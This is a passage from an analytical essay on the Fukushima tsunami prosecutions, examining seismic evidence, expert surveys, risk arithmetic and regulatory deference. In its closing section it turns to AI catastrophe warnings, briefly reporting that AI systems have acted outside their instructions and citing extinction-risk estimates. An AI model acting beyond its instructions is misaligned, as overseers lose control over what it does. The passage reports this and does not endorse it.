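The High Court agreed, finding that the attorneys had not shown, without relying on hindsight, how more enquiries would have led to a step that prevented the accident. The court thought such a duty would in effect have required the executives to prevent harm they could not foresee.

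A new estimate of how often tsunamis would reach the plant makes the trial judges' confidence look less secure. TEPCO commissioned it from a subsidiary in about November 2009. It indicated that a tsunami above 10 m would reach reactor 4 slightly less than once in 10,000 years, roughly ten times as often as the 2004 analysis had estimated. The subsidiary delivered it on 28 March 2011, after the disaster. The trial judges thought the civil engineering group might have received preliminary figures from late 2010 onwards, but the High Court found the testimony too unclear to establish this, and found no evidence that the figures had reached the executives.

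An executive who asked the right question that winter might therefore have learned that the estimated danger had grown considerably. The new estimate still relied on averaging conflicting expert opinions, and it would have come too late to build a sea wall. It could have supported an urgent report to the regulator, but it hardly proves that more enquiries would have saved the plant.

The High Court's objection is much weaker against a duty to report. The attorneys' duty would have required executives to look for evidence that might not have existed and to anticipate the result of an unfinished study. Kusano's would have required them only to pass on a figure that TEPCO already had, with any doubts its engineers wanted to add.

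### What a doubtful warning can still require

The High Court accepted that even a doubtful warning can require careful enquiry. It was satisfied with TEPCO's enquiries. That conclusion is reasonable for the period after 2008 but generous for the years before the company commissioned the 15.7 m estimate. However, a failure to enquire can support a conviction only if the findings would have led someone to prevent the harm.

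Cheap protective measures face the same problem of proof, and they were less simple than they sound. The High Court noted that engineers cannot design a watertight door without assuming how high and how forceful the water will be. Staff would also have needed training to use backup equipment during a flood. Some people within TEPCO objected that an offshore breakwater would push the tsunami's force onto neighbouring stretches of coast. Making the seawater pump motors watertight was a more modest project, which TEPCO was already considering before it had the 15.7 m estimate. A doubtful warning could reasonably have been enough to justify continuing that project, even if the project would not have prevented the 2011 disaster.

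Reporting the warning is the easiest of these duties to justify, because the operator does not have to resolve the scientific dispute or choose a design. Without this duty, the company that would lose most from a shutdown would decide whether the regulator heard about the danger. But Article 211 is a poor way to enforce it, because the prosecution has to prove that the silence caused deaths. A law that punished the failure to report in itself would not require this proof, and could apply before any accident.

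## How far the science supported the assessment

In March 2011, seismologists did not know whether a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima. The plate boundary ran past the prefecture without a break, but the sea floor changed along it, and nobody understood these earthquakes well enough to say how much the change mattered. All six seismologists who answered a 2004 survey gave the 2002 assessment's view some weight, but the analyses that TEPCO commissioned put the yearly chance of a tsunami above the plant's 10-metre ground at less than one in 10,000.

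### The plate boundary and the sea floor

The committee was describing only very general features when it wrote that the plate boundary had the same structure from Sanriku to Boso. The civil judges in the shareholders' case explained, in a judgment published by the Courts of Japan, that the boundary is almost level near the trench, steepens gradually towards the land, and carries a plate that has only recently begun to sink. The committee did not mean that the sea floor had the same detailed shape, rocks or sediment everywhere.

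Two members of the Earthquake Headquarters' panels told the criminal trial court that they had also had in mind a 1980 paper by Fukao and Kanjo, which reported that low-frequency earthquakes cluster within about 50 km of the trench on the landward side. Tsunami earthquakes also slip slowly, so such a belt would be evidence for a single zone. But the committee had not cited the paper, and it had made its zone 70 km wide, based on models of the 1896 and 1933 earthquakes. The Tokyo High Court (東京高等裁判所) noted that the assessment did not reconcile the two widths.

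The words "anywhere in the zone" came partly from the forecasting method. The seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki (2005), in *Long-term earthquake forecasts and the seismic hazard map project in Japan*, divided earthquakes into those that recur in a known place and those that do not. For the second kind, forecasters draw a boundary around an area and expect the next earthquake somewhere inside it. One expert witness called it rough to treat such varied sea floor as one area, but supposed that the committee could not have assessed Fukushima otherwise, because it had no past earthquakes there to work from.

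The main geological objection was that soft sediment was conspicuous only off Sanriku. As a plate sinks, such sediment can scrape off it and pile up in a wedge against the plate above, and many seismologists thought this wedge helped cause tsunami earthquakes. In a 2003 paper, two scientists suggested that many tsunami earthquakes were very large low-frequency earthquakes close to the trench. Either side could cite the paper, because the two thought such earthquakes could also happen off Fukushima and Ibaraki but might not become tsunami earthquakes there, where there was less soft sediment.

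The civil engineers had relied on similar differences in February 2002, when they placed no source off Fukushima. They thought the shape of the plate boundary suggested that tsunami earthquakes happen only in certain places. 時事通信's *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021) reports that a Tokyo High Court panel cited the conflict between the two publications when it ruled in January 2021 that the state could not have foreseen the tsunami from the assessment. The conflict is a good reason to doubt both publications, but it does not show which was wrong.

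The civil judges in the shareholders' case concluded that both the single-boundary view and the sediment view were only hypotheses. That seems right. The 1677 earthquake was hard to reconcile with the sediment view because it happened off Boso, well south of the conspicuous sediment, yet the committee counted it as a tsunami earthquake. If the committee was right, such earthquakes did not need the conditions found off Sanriku. But that did not show they could happen off Fukushima, where the sea floor might differ from both places.

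### The doubtful earthquakes of 1611 and 1677

The committee knew that two of its three earthquakes were doubtful. In the subcommittee that drafted the assessment, one professor suggested that the 1611 earthquake happened off Hokkaido or the Kuril Islands. A colleague replied that people at Miyako, in Iwate Prefecture, had heard a noise, so the source could not have been very far away, and that the known damage stretched from around Miyako south to the mouth of the Abukuma River. The head of the subcommittee settled on Sanriku and recorded the other possibility in a comment.

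The colleague had argued in print since 1995 that an undersea landslide caused the 1611 tsunami, but did not say so in the subcommittee. Both experts later moved closer to the committee's view. The professor withdrew the Hokkaido hypothesis in 2003. The colleague came to think a tsunami earthquake was the most likely explanation, though a break within the plate was also possible.

The dispute about the 1677 earthquake was over how far from land it had happened. One expert placed it closer to the coast than the trench-side zone. The secretariat said that the probability of a tsunami was what mattered in the end, and the head of the subcommittee replied that the earthquake was a tsunami earthquake on either view and should count. He acknowledged to the panel above the subcommittee that the source of the 1611 earthquake was unknown, and that problems might remain with assuming three earthquakes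 in 400 years and spreading them evenly along the trench.

Removing the 1611 earthquake would have lowered the estimated rate, but the committee would still have had one tsunami earthquake in the north and one in the south. Placing the 1677 earthquake closer to land would have damaged the assessment more, because that earthquake was the only one of the three outside Sanriku.

The High Court also treated a 1997 report by four government ministries as evidence against a single zone, because the report put the 1677 earthquake in a different region from Sanriku. However, that region stretched from Fukushima to Boso, so the ministries had grouped Fukushima with a place where a large tsunami had started. Their map was a reason to doubt that an earthquake like that of 1896 could occur off Fukushima, but it gave some support to assuming that one like that of 1677 could.

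### What a grade of C meant

Officials worried about this thin evidence before the assessment came out. The Cabinet Office's disaster-prevention staff objected that a shared structure, without supporting geological surveys, would not persuade people to spend heavily on defences. They asked the Earthquake Headquarters to make clear how reliable the information was. According to a progress report by the Headquarters, members of its policy committee also suggested on 26 August 2002 that users needed to know which forecasts were better founded.

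The Earthquake Research Committee published its grades the following March, in *プレートの沈み込みに伴う大地震に関する長期評価の信頼度について* (2003). They ran from A (high) to D (low) and rated the amount and quality of the data behind each forecast. For tsunami earthquakes near the Japan Trench, the grades were:

| Part of the forecast | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Location | C | Only one to three similar earthquakes were known in the zone. The committee expected another somewhere in it but could not say where. |
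| Probability | C | Only two to four similar earthquakes were known, and the committee calculated the probability from that count. |
| Size | A | The committee judged sizes by how many past earthquakes it could consult and how much they varied. The three here had tsunami magnitudes of 8.0 to 8.4. |

The committee called a C "slightly low". In an earlier report on its work it had described the third of its four steps simply as "low", so the final wording was a little gentler. The grades were also relative. Across all 18 earthquakes that the committee graded, they fell as follows:

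| Grade | Location | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

The committee therefore gave the forecast for the trench the lowest location grade it gave to any of the 18. The forecasts for great earthquakes in the Nankai and Tonankai areas, off south-western Japan, had an A for location, probability and size. The records for those areas were much better, with four or five past earthquakes in roughly the same places.

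The committee warned that the grade for probability showed how reliable the figure was, not how soon the earthquake might come, so a low grade did not mean that the danger was low. If an area has had three earthquakes in 400 years, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 0.6 to 8.8 earthquakes in that time. The chance of at least one in 30 years could then be anything from about 5% to 48%, although the committee's best estimate was 20%. A planner who learned that the estimate was unreliable therefore had as much reason to think it too low as too high.

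The grade for location is harder to interpret. Its definition assumed that another earthquake would happen somewhere in the zone, which supports the designated attorneys' reading that the doubt was about where in the zone it would strike. But the committee assumed the zone's boundaries were correct, so the grade was not evidence that the committee had been right to include Fukushima.

The High Court thought readers would combine the two C grades and see the overall reliability as fairly low. Both grades were low because the committee knew of only three earthquakes, so combining them probably counts the same weakness twice.

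### How the experts divided their votes

TEPCO's engineers could also gauge scientific opinion from two surveys by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE). In 2004 the society surveyed 31 members and secretaries of its tsunami subcommittee and five outside experts, and 35 replied. It asked them to divide a total weight of 1 between competing views, giving more to the view they thought more likely to be correct.

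One question asked whether tsunami earthquakes happened only off Sanriku and Boso, where they were already known, or could happen anywhere along the trench. The six seismologists answered as follows:

| Seismologists | Weight for "only in the known places" | Weight for "anywhere" |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 |

This is the 0.6 that TEPCO's staff showed Muto in June 2008. The average across all respondents was much lower, at 0.41 for "anywhere". The society counted each seismologist's answer four times to reflect their expertise. TEPCO's consultants used the survey as a guide and gave the two views 0.5 each in their 2004 analysis. Support for the assessment thus ranged from 0.41 to 0.6, depending on whose answers were included and how they were weighted.

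The survey was not an independent check on the assessment either. Of the two seismologists who gave "anywhere" the full weight, one had led the subcommittee that drafted the assessment and the other had taken part in the committee that approved it. Without their answers, the average weight for "anywhere" falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Both knew the subject well, so their answers should not be ignored, but they were repeating a judgment they had already made.

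The civil judges were uneasy about answers that gave one view a weight of 1, because the society had asked for weights to reflect uncertainty about which view was correct, and these answers denied that uncertainty. The criminal court objected to the survey as a whole. It noted that American guidance on earthquake hazards calls for a careful process to establish the range of opinion among scientists, whereas the society had simply collected forms. The answers varied widely, and the respondents did not all seem to understand the questions in the same way. These are good objections to treating 0.6 as a measurement, but the answers still show that several well-informed seismologists took the possibility seriously.

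The society repeated the exercise in the financial year ending in March 2009. It sent out 39 forms and received 34 replies, with between 10 and 28 answers to each question, according to 土木学会's *ロジックツリーの重みのアンケート結果(平成20年度)* (2014). This time the question offered three models:

| Model | Average of eight seismologists | Weight in TEPCO's second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Only off Sanriku and Boso | 0.325 | 0.40 |
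| Anywhere, but with less slip in the south, like the 1677 earthquake | 0.2875 | 0.35 |
| Anywhere, and as large as the 1896 earthquake | 0.3875 | 0.25 |

The society again counted each seismologist four times. It then turned the totals into weights with the d'Hondt method, which many countries use to share out seats in parliament. It divided each model's total by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gave a share of 0.05 to each of the 20 largest results. The weights in TEPCO's analysis equal eight, seven and five of those shares.

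The new question separated two claims that the first survey had combined. In TEPCO's analysis, "anywhere" again had a weight of 0.6, but more than half of that went to the model with less slip in the south. The 15.7 m estimate depended on the third model, which had a weight of 0.25. The seismologists gave that model more support than either of the others, so its low weight came largely from how the society and TEPCO's consultants had combined the answers.

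### From support for a theory to a chance of flooding

TEPCO's consultants used the weights in a logic tree, a method for calculating a risk when experts disagree about its cause. Each theory forms a branch. The engineers calculate how often a tsunami would exceed a certain height if that theory were true, multiply the result by the theory's weight, and add up the branches. With the weights that Muto saw, the calculation would be:

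yearly frequency = 0.6 × frequency if the earthquakes can happen anywhere + 0.4 × frequency if they happen only in the known places

The 0.6 is therefore the weight for a theory about where earthquakes can happen. It is not the chance that one will happen, still less that one will flood the plant. Suppose the theory is true and a tsunami earthquake strikes the stretch off Fukushima once in 530 years, as the committee's figures imply. Suppose also that one in 20 of these earthquakes sends water above 10 m at the plant. That last number is invented for the example. Ignoring other sources, the yearly frequency is:

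0.6 × 1/530 × 1/20 ≈ 1/17,700

This gives a chance of about 0.17% over 30 years. An expert could think the assessment more likely right than wrong and still consider a flood very unlikely in the plant's lifetime. One professor gave "anywhere" a weight of 0.6 in the 2004 survey, and by June 2008 had advised TEPCO to consider the earthquake as a tsunami source. That October, the professor said that using it in the seismic recheck would be rather excessive and questioned pursuing such a small possibility. The professor's advice to TEPCO had changed, but the October opinion was consistent with the 0.6 weight.

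TEPCO's two analyses, delivered in 2004 and 2011, went through this calculation with many more branches. The High Court compared the 2004 result with the safety goals of 2006, which are also yearly chances. Over 30 years, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 becomes:

1 − exp(−30 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

The other figures convert in the same way:

| | Yearly chance | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
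| Tsunami above 10 m, 2004 analysis | slightly under 1 in 100,000 | slightly under 0.03% |
| Tsunami above 10 m, analysis delivered in 2011 | slightly under 1 in 10,000 | slightly under 0.3% |
| Goal for containment failure | about 1 in 100,000 | about 0.03% |
| Goal for core damage | about 1 in 10,000 | about 0.3% |

The court concluded that the 2004 result was broadly within limits that Japanese and foreign authorities then considered tolerable. The second result was just below the goal for core damage but nearly ten times the goal for containment failure, so it would have been much less reassuring.

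The civil judges pointed out that the comparison is only approximate, because TEPCO had calculated how often tsunamis would arrive but not how likely they were to cause an accident. Some floods might not damage the core, so core damage from a tsunami above 10 m had to be less likely than the tsunami itself. It may not have been much less likely, however, because the plant had no defence against water at that height. The criminal court itself accepted that such a flood might lead directly to core damage and containment failure.

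The tenfold difference between the two analyses is as important as either result. Most of the increase must have come from changes to the calculation other than the new weights, since giving the assessment full weight would at most have doubled the 2004 figure. In the second analysis, a tsunami above 15 m had a yearly chance of slightly under one in 100,000, about the same as a tsunami above 10 m in the first. An estimate that could change so much in a few years was poor evidence either that the plant was safe or that a flood was close.

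### Models of the 869 and 1677 earthquakes

The Jogan earthquake of 869 was important because it could be modelled without relying on the disputed zone. From 2005, researchers in a five-year project studied the sand that its tsunami had left on the coast. In October 2008, TEPCO obtained a draft paper that used these deposits to model the earthquake's source. TEPCO's consultants calculated that the same tsunami would reach a height of about 9 m in front of the plant's water intakes. TEPCO later tried a newer model, from a 2010 paper by Yuichi Namegaya and colleagues, and got a lower figure.

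The physical evidence was good but incomplete. Researchers had studied the plains around Ishinomaki and Sendai, north of Fukushima, quite thoroughly, but the 2010 paper said they still needed to survey the coast south of Ukedo, a district of Namie just north of the plant. The scientist behind the 2008 model acknowledged its limits. At its meeting on 2 March 2011, JSCE's subcommittee planned to keep collecting evidence because the model might change. The sand deposits proved that a great tsunami had struck the region, but researchers could not yet say reliably how high a similar tsunami would be at Fukushima Daiichi.

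The model of the 1677 earthquake gave the higher figure, 13.552 m. Ibaraki Prefecture had published its own model in October 2007, drawing on a new survey of how high the tsunami had reached between Chiba and Fukushima. TEPCO's consultants took the civil engineers' fault model for the same earthquake, extended it 80 km north and adjusted it to match Ibaraki's. They then moved it along the trench to find the worst position for the plant.

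The better record of the 1677 tsunami made the size of the fault more credible, but the 13.552 m and 15.7 m figures were not independent warnings, because both were wrong if tsunami earthquakes were confined to the known places. The Jogan result did not depend on where tsunami earthquakes could occur, so it was arguably the better ground for concern, although its calculated tsunami was lower.

### What later evidence can prove

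The 2011 earthquake seemed to many people to vindicate the assessment. In the second edition, published that November, the Earthquake Research Committee reported large slip in part of the zone along the trench and included the sea off Fukushima in the area that ruptured. According to the High Court, scientists generally think that a tsunami earthquake and a Jogan-type earthquake happened at the same time.

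The committee had not forecast that several zones would break together, and its A grade for size did not allow for that possibility. The Earthquake Headquarters' secretariat admitted in 2011 that its method had been unable to predict the earthquake and needed revision.

In February 2019, the committee replaced the assessment with *日本海溝沿いの地震活動の長期評価*, which covers the trench from eastern Aomori to Boso. The designated attorneys argued that the new assessment confirmed the 2002 view of where tsunami earthquakes could happen by leaving it unchanged. They also argued that the committee's silence about the sediment wedge showed that the difference between north and south had never been important.

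The High Court replied that the committee still described the cause of tsunami earthquakes as poorly understood. The revision called for more surveys of the sea floor near the trench and better ways of handling uncertainty in the probabilities. The court thought this showed the limits of the 2002 assessment, but it showed the limits of the sediment theory just as much, since that theory was also meant to explain how these earthquakes happen.

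The court was right on the attorneys' main point. A later discovery can show that a forecast was true, but not that the forecaster had good evidence for it. By 2019 the committee could study an earthquake in which the fault had slipped more than 50 m, which nobody at TEPCO could do in 2008. Likewise, if the 2011 earthquake had left Fukushima undamaged, the three historical earthquakes and the continuous plate boundary would have been no weaker as evidence.

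TEPCO received the second tsunami analysis after the disaster, but its consultants had based it on opinions and methods that existed beforehand. JSCE's engineers had completed the method in March 2009, though they called it an interim summary. When they published it in September 2011 as *確率論的津波ハザード解析の方法*, they corrected some drawings and noted that they had not yet taken the 2011 earthquake into account. The analysis is therefore fair evidence of what TEPCO could have learned from the science available before the disaster if the calculation had been ready sooner.

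## Whether limited use by regulators and other companies showed the warning was weak

Most of the public bodies and companies that planned for tsunamis on this coast did not plan for the earthquake that the 2002 assessment placed off Fukushima. The criminal courts counted this against the assessment. But hardly any of these bodies and companies had examined the seismology and rejected it, and the nuclear regulator had dropped a request for a tsunami calculation after TEPCO resisted.

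### The disaster planners

The Central Disaster Management Council sets Japan's disaster policy. The prime minister chairs it, and its members include the whole cabinet. In January 2006 its expert panel on the Japan and Kuril trenches reported on which earthquakes the country should prepare for. The panel chose large earthquakes that had demonstrably happened more than once. When it knew of only one occurrence, it assumed the interval between such earthquakes was long and the next one was unlikely to come soon.

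This rule excluded earthquakes on the plate boundary off Fukushima and Ibaraki. It also excluded a repeat of the 1677 earthquake, at least until researchers had studied more tsunami deposits. The panel kept an earthquake like the one in 1896, but only off Sanriku, where it thought the 1611 earthquake had ruptured the same area. Fukushima and Ibaraki prefectures did not adopt the assessment's conclusion in their flood maps either.

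The designated attorneys argued that these bodies were planning for ordinary disasters, not for nuclear plants. The Tokyo High Court (東京高等裁判所) found no evidence that the bodies had left the earthquake out for that reason. The civil judges in the shareholders' case noted that some members of the council's panel had objected to the omission, but still held that it counted somewhat against the assessment, whatever the reason for it.

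The panel's rule matters more than its motive. The panel excluded every earthquake without a known repeat, so it did not have to decide whether such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima. That rule may be sensible for dividing a limited budget among coastal towns, but it could exclude an earthquake simply for being rare, and the 2006 safety guideline required reactors to withstand very rare tsunamis.

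The council was also not entirely independent of the assessment's earlier critics. It sits within the Cabinet Office, whose disaster staff had objected to the assessment in 2002. According to the civil judges, those staff would have preferred the Earthquake Headquarters not to publish it.

The land ministry used the assessment after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, when it set up a committee on tsunami defences and gave the members a map showing the 20% probability for the whole trench zone. The civil judges gave this no weight, because the ministry had copied the figures without checking their reliability and only one of the committee's 12 members specialised in earthquakes or tsunamis. That is a good reason, but the judges did not apply it evenly, because they counted the council's omission against the assessment even though the omission followed from a general rule about repeated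 earthquakes.

### The regulator's "reference information"

In May 2009 the nuclear regulator adopted an internal rule for sorting new scientific findings into three groups:

- new findings that operators had to reflect in their safety evaluations
- related findings that might lead to a re-evaluation
- reference information.

It put the March 2009 revision of the assessment in the lowest group, and both lower criminal courts cited this. But the High Court also noted that the revision had added no grounds for the claim about the trench. An official who had to decide whether the revision contained anything new could have called it reference information without doubting the original claim.

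The attorneys pointed out that the national map of expected shaking drew on the same assessment, and that the regulator had put the map in the middle group. The High Court replied that the map combined many assessments of varying reliability and offered no new support for this one. The court was right, but its reply also shows that we can learn little about the claim itself from the regulator's labels.

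A check of the Onagawa plant gives the courts better support. When the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a government body that checked operators' calculations, reviewed Tohoku Electric's recheck of the plant, it used a model of the 869 Jogan earthquake as the latest knowledge, but not the assessment's earthquake. The authorities were therefore willing to go beyond the civil engineers' method when they had physical evidence, in this case sand left by the Jogan tsunami.

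### Onagawa and Tokai No. 2

Tohoku Electric also did not use the assessment. It modelled an earthquake like the one in 1896 only where the civil engineers had placed it, and the safety organisation judged the result sound. But the company had less at stake than TEPCO. When Takekuro asked about other plants at a meeting in February 2009, a TEPCO engineer told him that Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant stood on high ground.

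The Japan Atomic Power Company, which ran Tokai No. 2 in Ibaraki, took the assessment more seriously. On 5 August 2008, five days after Muto decided to consult the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), its managing committee approved further study of defences based on the assessment. When staff discussed TEPCO's plan, someone asked whether it was all right to put things off like this. The company eventually supported the plan and decided to leave the assessment out of its own recheck report.

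The company nevertheless built more than that report would have required. It was already planning to use soil left over from ground improvement to build an embankment rising more than 10 m above the local datum. The embankment would keep out a tsunami from an earthquake like that of 1677, even one in the zone the assessment described. But an earthquake like that of 1896 would raise the water to 12.24 m and flood the site. To avoid redoing the work later, the company also fitted waterproof doors, shutters and sills. The work ran from December 2008 to September 2009.

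The civil judges noted that the company had not worked out what forces the doors had to withstand and had not made the buildings properly watertight. They did not think that foreseeing a concrete danger had led it to act. Still, another operator had looked at the same disputed assessment and found some modest works worth doing within a year. But it kept its reactor running, so its example supports a duty to take light precautions much better than a duty to shut down.

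### What TEPCO's engineers expected

The same distinction affects the evidence of TEPCO's own engineers, who thought that the seismic recheck would have to include the assessment. The head of the tsunami study group testified that the committee's claim was very hard to rebut because the committee had given no scientific grounds for it. He added that a seismologist due to review the recheck wanted TEPCO to adopt the assessment. A colleague pointed out that this reviewer had given all the weight to the "anywhere along the trench" option in the 2004 survey.

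The courts therefore read the engineers' advice as a prediction of what the reviewers would insist on. The engineers could make that prediction without believing the warning themselves.

This is a sound reading of what the engineers believed, but their prediction is also evidence of the assessment's standing. If they were right, TEPCO could not have got its recheck through review without taking the assessment into account, which makes it hard to argue that nuclear regulation had disregarded it. The official examining the recheck disagreed with them, and nobody found out who was right. TEPCO had postponed its tsunami evaluation to the final reports, which by February 2009 it expected to submit, reactor by reactor, between April 2010 and November 2012. By March 2011 the reviewers had not ruled on the assessment, partly because TEPCO had not yet given them a final tsunami evaluation.

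### The exchange of August 2002

TEPCO had influenced the regulator's handling of the assessment from the start. On 5 August 2002, five days after the committee published it, the regulator asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami it implied for Fukushima Daiichi. According to the civil judges, a TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes. The regulator and TEPCO eventually agreed that TEPCO would first find out how the committee had reached its view.

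The engineer emailed the committee member who had objected to its conclusion, a seismologist who had also worked on the civil engineers' method. The seismologist explained that the committee could not tell exactly where the 1611 and 1677 earthquakes had started, so it had decided that the next one could happen anywhere near the trench.

The engineer passed this on, and TEPCO added that the plate boundary and its sediment were different off Sanriku. The regulator then let TEPCO leave the assessment to the research on tsunami probabilities. The civil judges found no later instruction to TEPCO based on the assessment.

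The shareholders accused the engineer of misreporting the seismologist's answer, but the judges compared the engineer's account with the answer and rejected the accusation. TEPCO's engineers were puzzled that some of the same scholars had helped to produce two such different publications, and the High Court took the charitable view that the engineers might have been trying to reconcile the publications.

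That may well explain why TEPCO preferred the probability research, but not why it resisted the calculation, which could have been done without anyone having to believe the assessment. Because TEPCO resisted it, the regulator accepted the company's plan without knowing that the assessment implied a tsunami well above the level of the site.

### The circularity objection

If the industry helped shape what the regulator asked for, it cannot cite the regulator's silence as proof that a warning lacked credibility. The attorneys made a similar argument on appeal, saying that the regulator had uncritically followed TEPCO, which knew the most about the plant, and that Tohoku Electric had made the same mistake. The High Court replied that they were reasoning backwards from the verdict they wanted.

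The attorneys had some support in the findings of an independent commission that Japan's parliament, the Diet, created in 2011 to investigate the accident. The commission reported in July 2012 that Japan had not separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission wrote that TEPCO had "manipulated its cozy relationship with regulators to take the teeth out of regulations". In one of its examples, which resembles the exchange of August 2002, the regulator thought a complete loss of power improbable, so instead of pressing TEPCO to prepare for one, it asked the company to explain why new precautions were unnecessary.

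These findings make the regulator's silence much less reassuring. But they describe a relationship over many years and do not prove that TEPCO caused the decision to file the 2009 revision as reference information. The commission also did its work after the disaster and did not have to prove any individual's guilt.

The industry also had a large part in developing the civil engineers' method, which the regulator used in safety reviews. Of the 29 members of the committee behind it, 17 worked for power companies, their affiliates or firms doing the research, and three worked for the electricity industry's research institute. The other nine were academics. One of TEPCO's engineers testified at the criminal trial that power companies had paid for the society's research. The civil judges found no evidence that the discussion was biased and noted that the American nuclear regulator ranked the method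 among the most advanced in the world.

That praise does not rule out a weakness in how the method chose earthquakes. According to slides from the Science Council of Japan, the method relied on past tsunamis that had left reasonably reliable traces, while the government's guidance for local disaster planning also covered the largest conceivable earthquake. So in practice the nuclear standard could be narrower than the one for ordinary towns.

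It also left almost no margin for the emergency seawater pumps. According to a briefing record quoted in a civil judgment that Japan's science ministry posted online (MEXT, 2026), the pump motors stood at 5.6 m, exactly the height of the calculated tsunami. Tests had shown that the motors would fail about a minute after the water reached them.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the objection matters. Whether a public body ignores a warning is informative only if it would be more likely to ignore a weak warning than a sound one:

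strength of the evidence = chance of ignoring a weak warning ÷ chance of ignoring a sound warning

Suppose three regulators or companies judge a warning independently, and each is twice as likely to ignore a weak warning as a sound one. If all three ignore it, the odds that it is weak rise by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If two of them copy the first, the odds only double. If two copy the first, and the first would have accepted the operator's assurances whether the warning was weak or sound, the odds do not change.

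The regulator's silence is closest to that last case. The other operators were not fully independent either, since they discussed TEPCO's plan with TEPCO and then did not object to it. But there is no evidence that TEPCO influenced the disaster council or the prefectures, so the objection weakens the courts' evidence without eliminating it. The objection also does not provide the scientific support that the committee had left out.

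### What the executives could rely on

Criminal courts judge individuals by the standards and advice available to them. A regulator's approval can therefore give an executive good reason to feel reassured if he does not know how the regulator reached its view, even if the approval is poor evidence about an earthquake. Katsumata was not yet TEPCO's president in August 2002. The High Court found no evidence that any of the three executives knew the details of the assessment before June 2008, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for what an engineer had told the regulator six years earlier.

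This answer is weaker for Muto after July 2008. TEPCO asked the outside experts and other operators for their views on his plan only after he had chosen it. Their answers could still reassure him somewhat, because they were free to object. The regulator's silence should have reassured him much less, because he knew of the 15.7 m estimate and TEPCO had not reported it to the regulator.

Letting common practice decide how much care the law requires is also dangerous, because if every operator agrees to do little, each can cite the others' practice in its own defence. But the High Court did not treat regulation and common practice as a complete defence, so a later court could give them less weight if it had proof that the accused had shaped them.

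### Honest doubt or convenient delay

Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for the groups that had campaigned for the prosecution, told a public meeting in January 2019 that TEPCO had consulted JSCE as a delaying tactic. The courts disagreed. Documents from before the accident give some support to both views.

Doubts about a warning are more credible if people voice them before they know what it will require of them. According to another civil judgment that MEXT (2026) has posted, a critic wrote to the chair of the Earthquake Research Committee on 8 August 2002. The critic said that the 1611 earthquake might have broken the plate itself rather than the boundary, and asked the committee to state that this assessment was far more uncertain than those for Miyagi and the Nankai Trough. The chair defended the committee's view of 1611 but acknowledged the uncertainty and promised to consider how to express it.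 TEPCO's doubts also date from that August, before it had the 15.7 m figure. This suggests that its doubts were genuine, although the company had just resisted a request to produce such a figure.

When TEPCO applied the civil engineers' method in 2002, it found that the water might reach the motor of a seawater pump at reactor 6. It raised the motor, even though it thought the reactor would have had emergency power without that pump, according to a judgment from MEXT (2026). It did not respond in the same way to the 15.7 m estimate, which was more expensive to act on. Either the weaker evidence for the assessment or the higher cost could explain the difference.

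A TEPCO paper from the summer of 2008 suggests that both mattered. An engineer wrote it for a meeting with other operators after Muto's decision. He said that TEPCO had no seismological data to refute the assessment, and that if the company adopted it, it could not build the necessary defences quickly. He proposed about three years of research, during which the recheck would use the existing method. The time needed to build defences has no bearing on whether an earthquake is likely, so his mention of it is the clearest written sign that convenience influenced the plan. But he also proposed that TEPCO take whatever measures it could in the meantime, which does not look like an attempt to avoid dealing with the problem.

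The staff's June 2008 briefing paper for Muto is harder to interpret. It mentioned a "risk" in showing outside experts the current results. The staff might have feared that the experts would demand immediate action, or only that an unfinished calculation would mislead them. A message explaining the remark would be valuable evidence.

What TEPCO told the regulator also matters. In a timeline published after the accident, TEPCO (2011) recorded that it briefed the regulator on the Jogan tsunami in August and September 2009. It did not report the much higher 15.7 m estimate until March 2011. This reporting looks selective, but a reviewer had asked about the Jogan earthquake in June 2009, so TEPCO may have just been answering that question.

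TEPCO's survey of the coast for tsunami deposits could have produced unwelcome results, as a genuine inquiry should be able to. TEPCO found no trace of the Jogan tsunami in southern Fukushima and submitted the results to a scientific conference.

A genuine inquiry should also finish in time to be useful. According to JSCE (2011), the society worked on tsunamis in phases of two or three years and scheduled its review of new earthquake sources for the financial years 2009 to 2011. TEPCO therefore could not expect an answer before its original deadline for the recheck. Muto's promise to act on the study's results would have been more convincing if it had included a date for a decision and some protection in the meantime.

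TEPCO's doubts were probably genuine, but it also had good reasons not to resolve them quickly. Proof of a deliberate delay would have damaged the executives' defence by suggesting that they took the danger more seriously than they admitted, but it would not have been enough to convict them, because the attorneys would still have needed to prove a realistic danger.

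## What warnings of AI catastrophe claim and how far experts agree

The Fukushima courts had to weigh one official assessment of one type of earthquake. Warnings of AI catastrophe come from company employees, academics and government-backed panels, and they concern different dangers. Some warn that AI could kill everyone. Others warn that it is close to helping attackers break into computers or make biological weapons, or point to AI systems that have already acted outside their instructions. There is good evidence that systems have acted this way and mixed evidence on weapons, but almost no basis for calculating a probability of extinction.

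### Warnings of human extinction

In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, as AFP recounts in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. The statement included no probability or date.

The warnings of September 2026 were more specific. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop deep learning, told the BBC that an estimate of 10% within a decade was not unreasonable.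 He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", which International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also reports.

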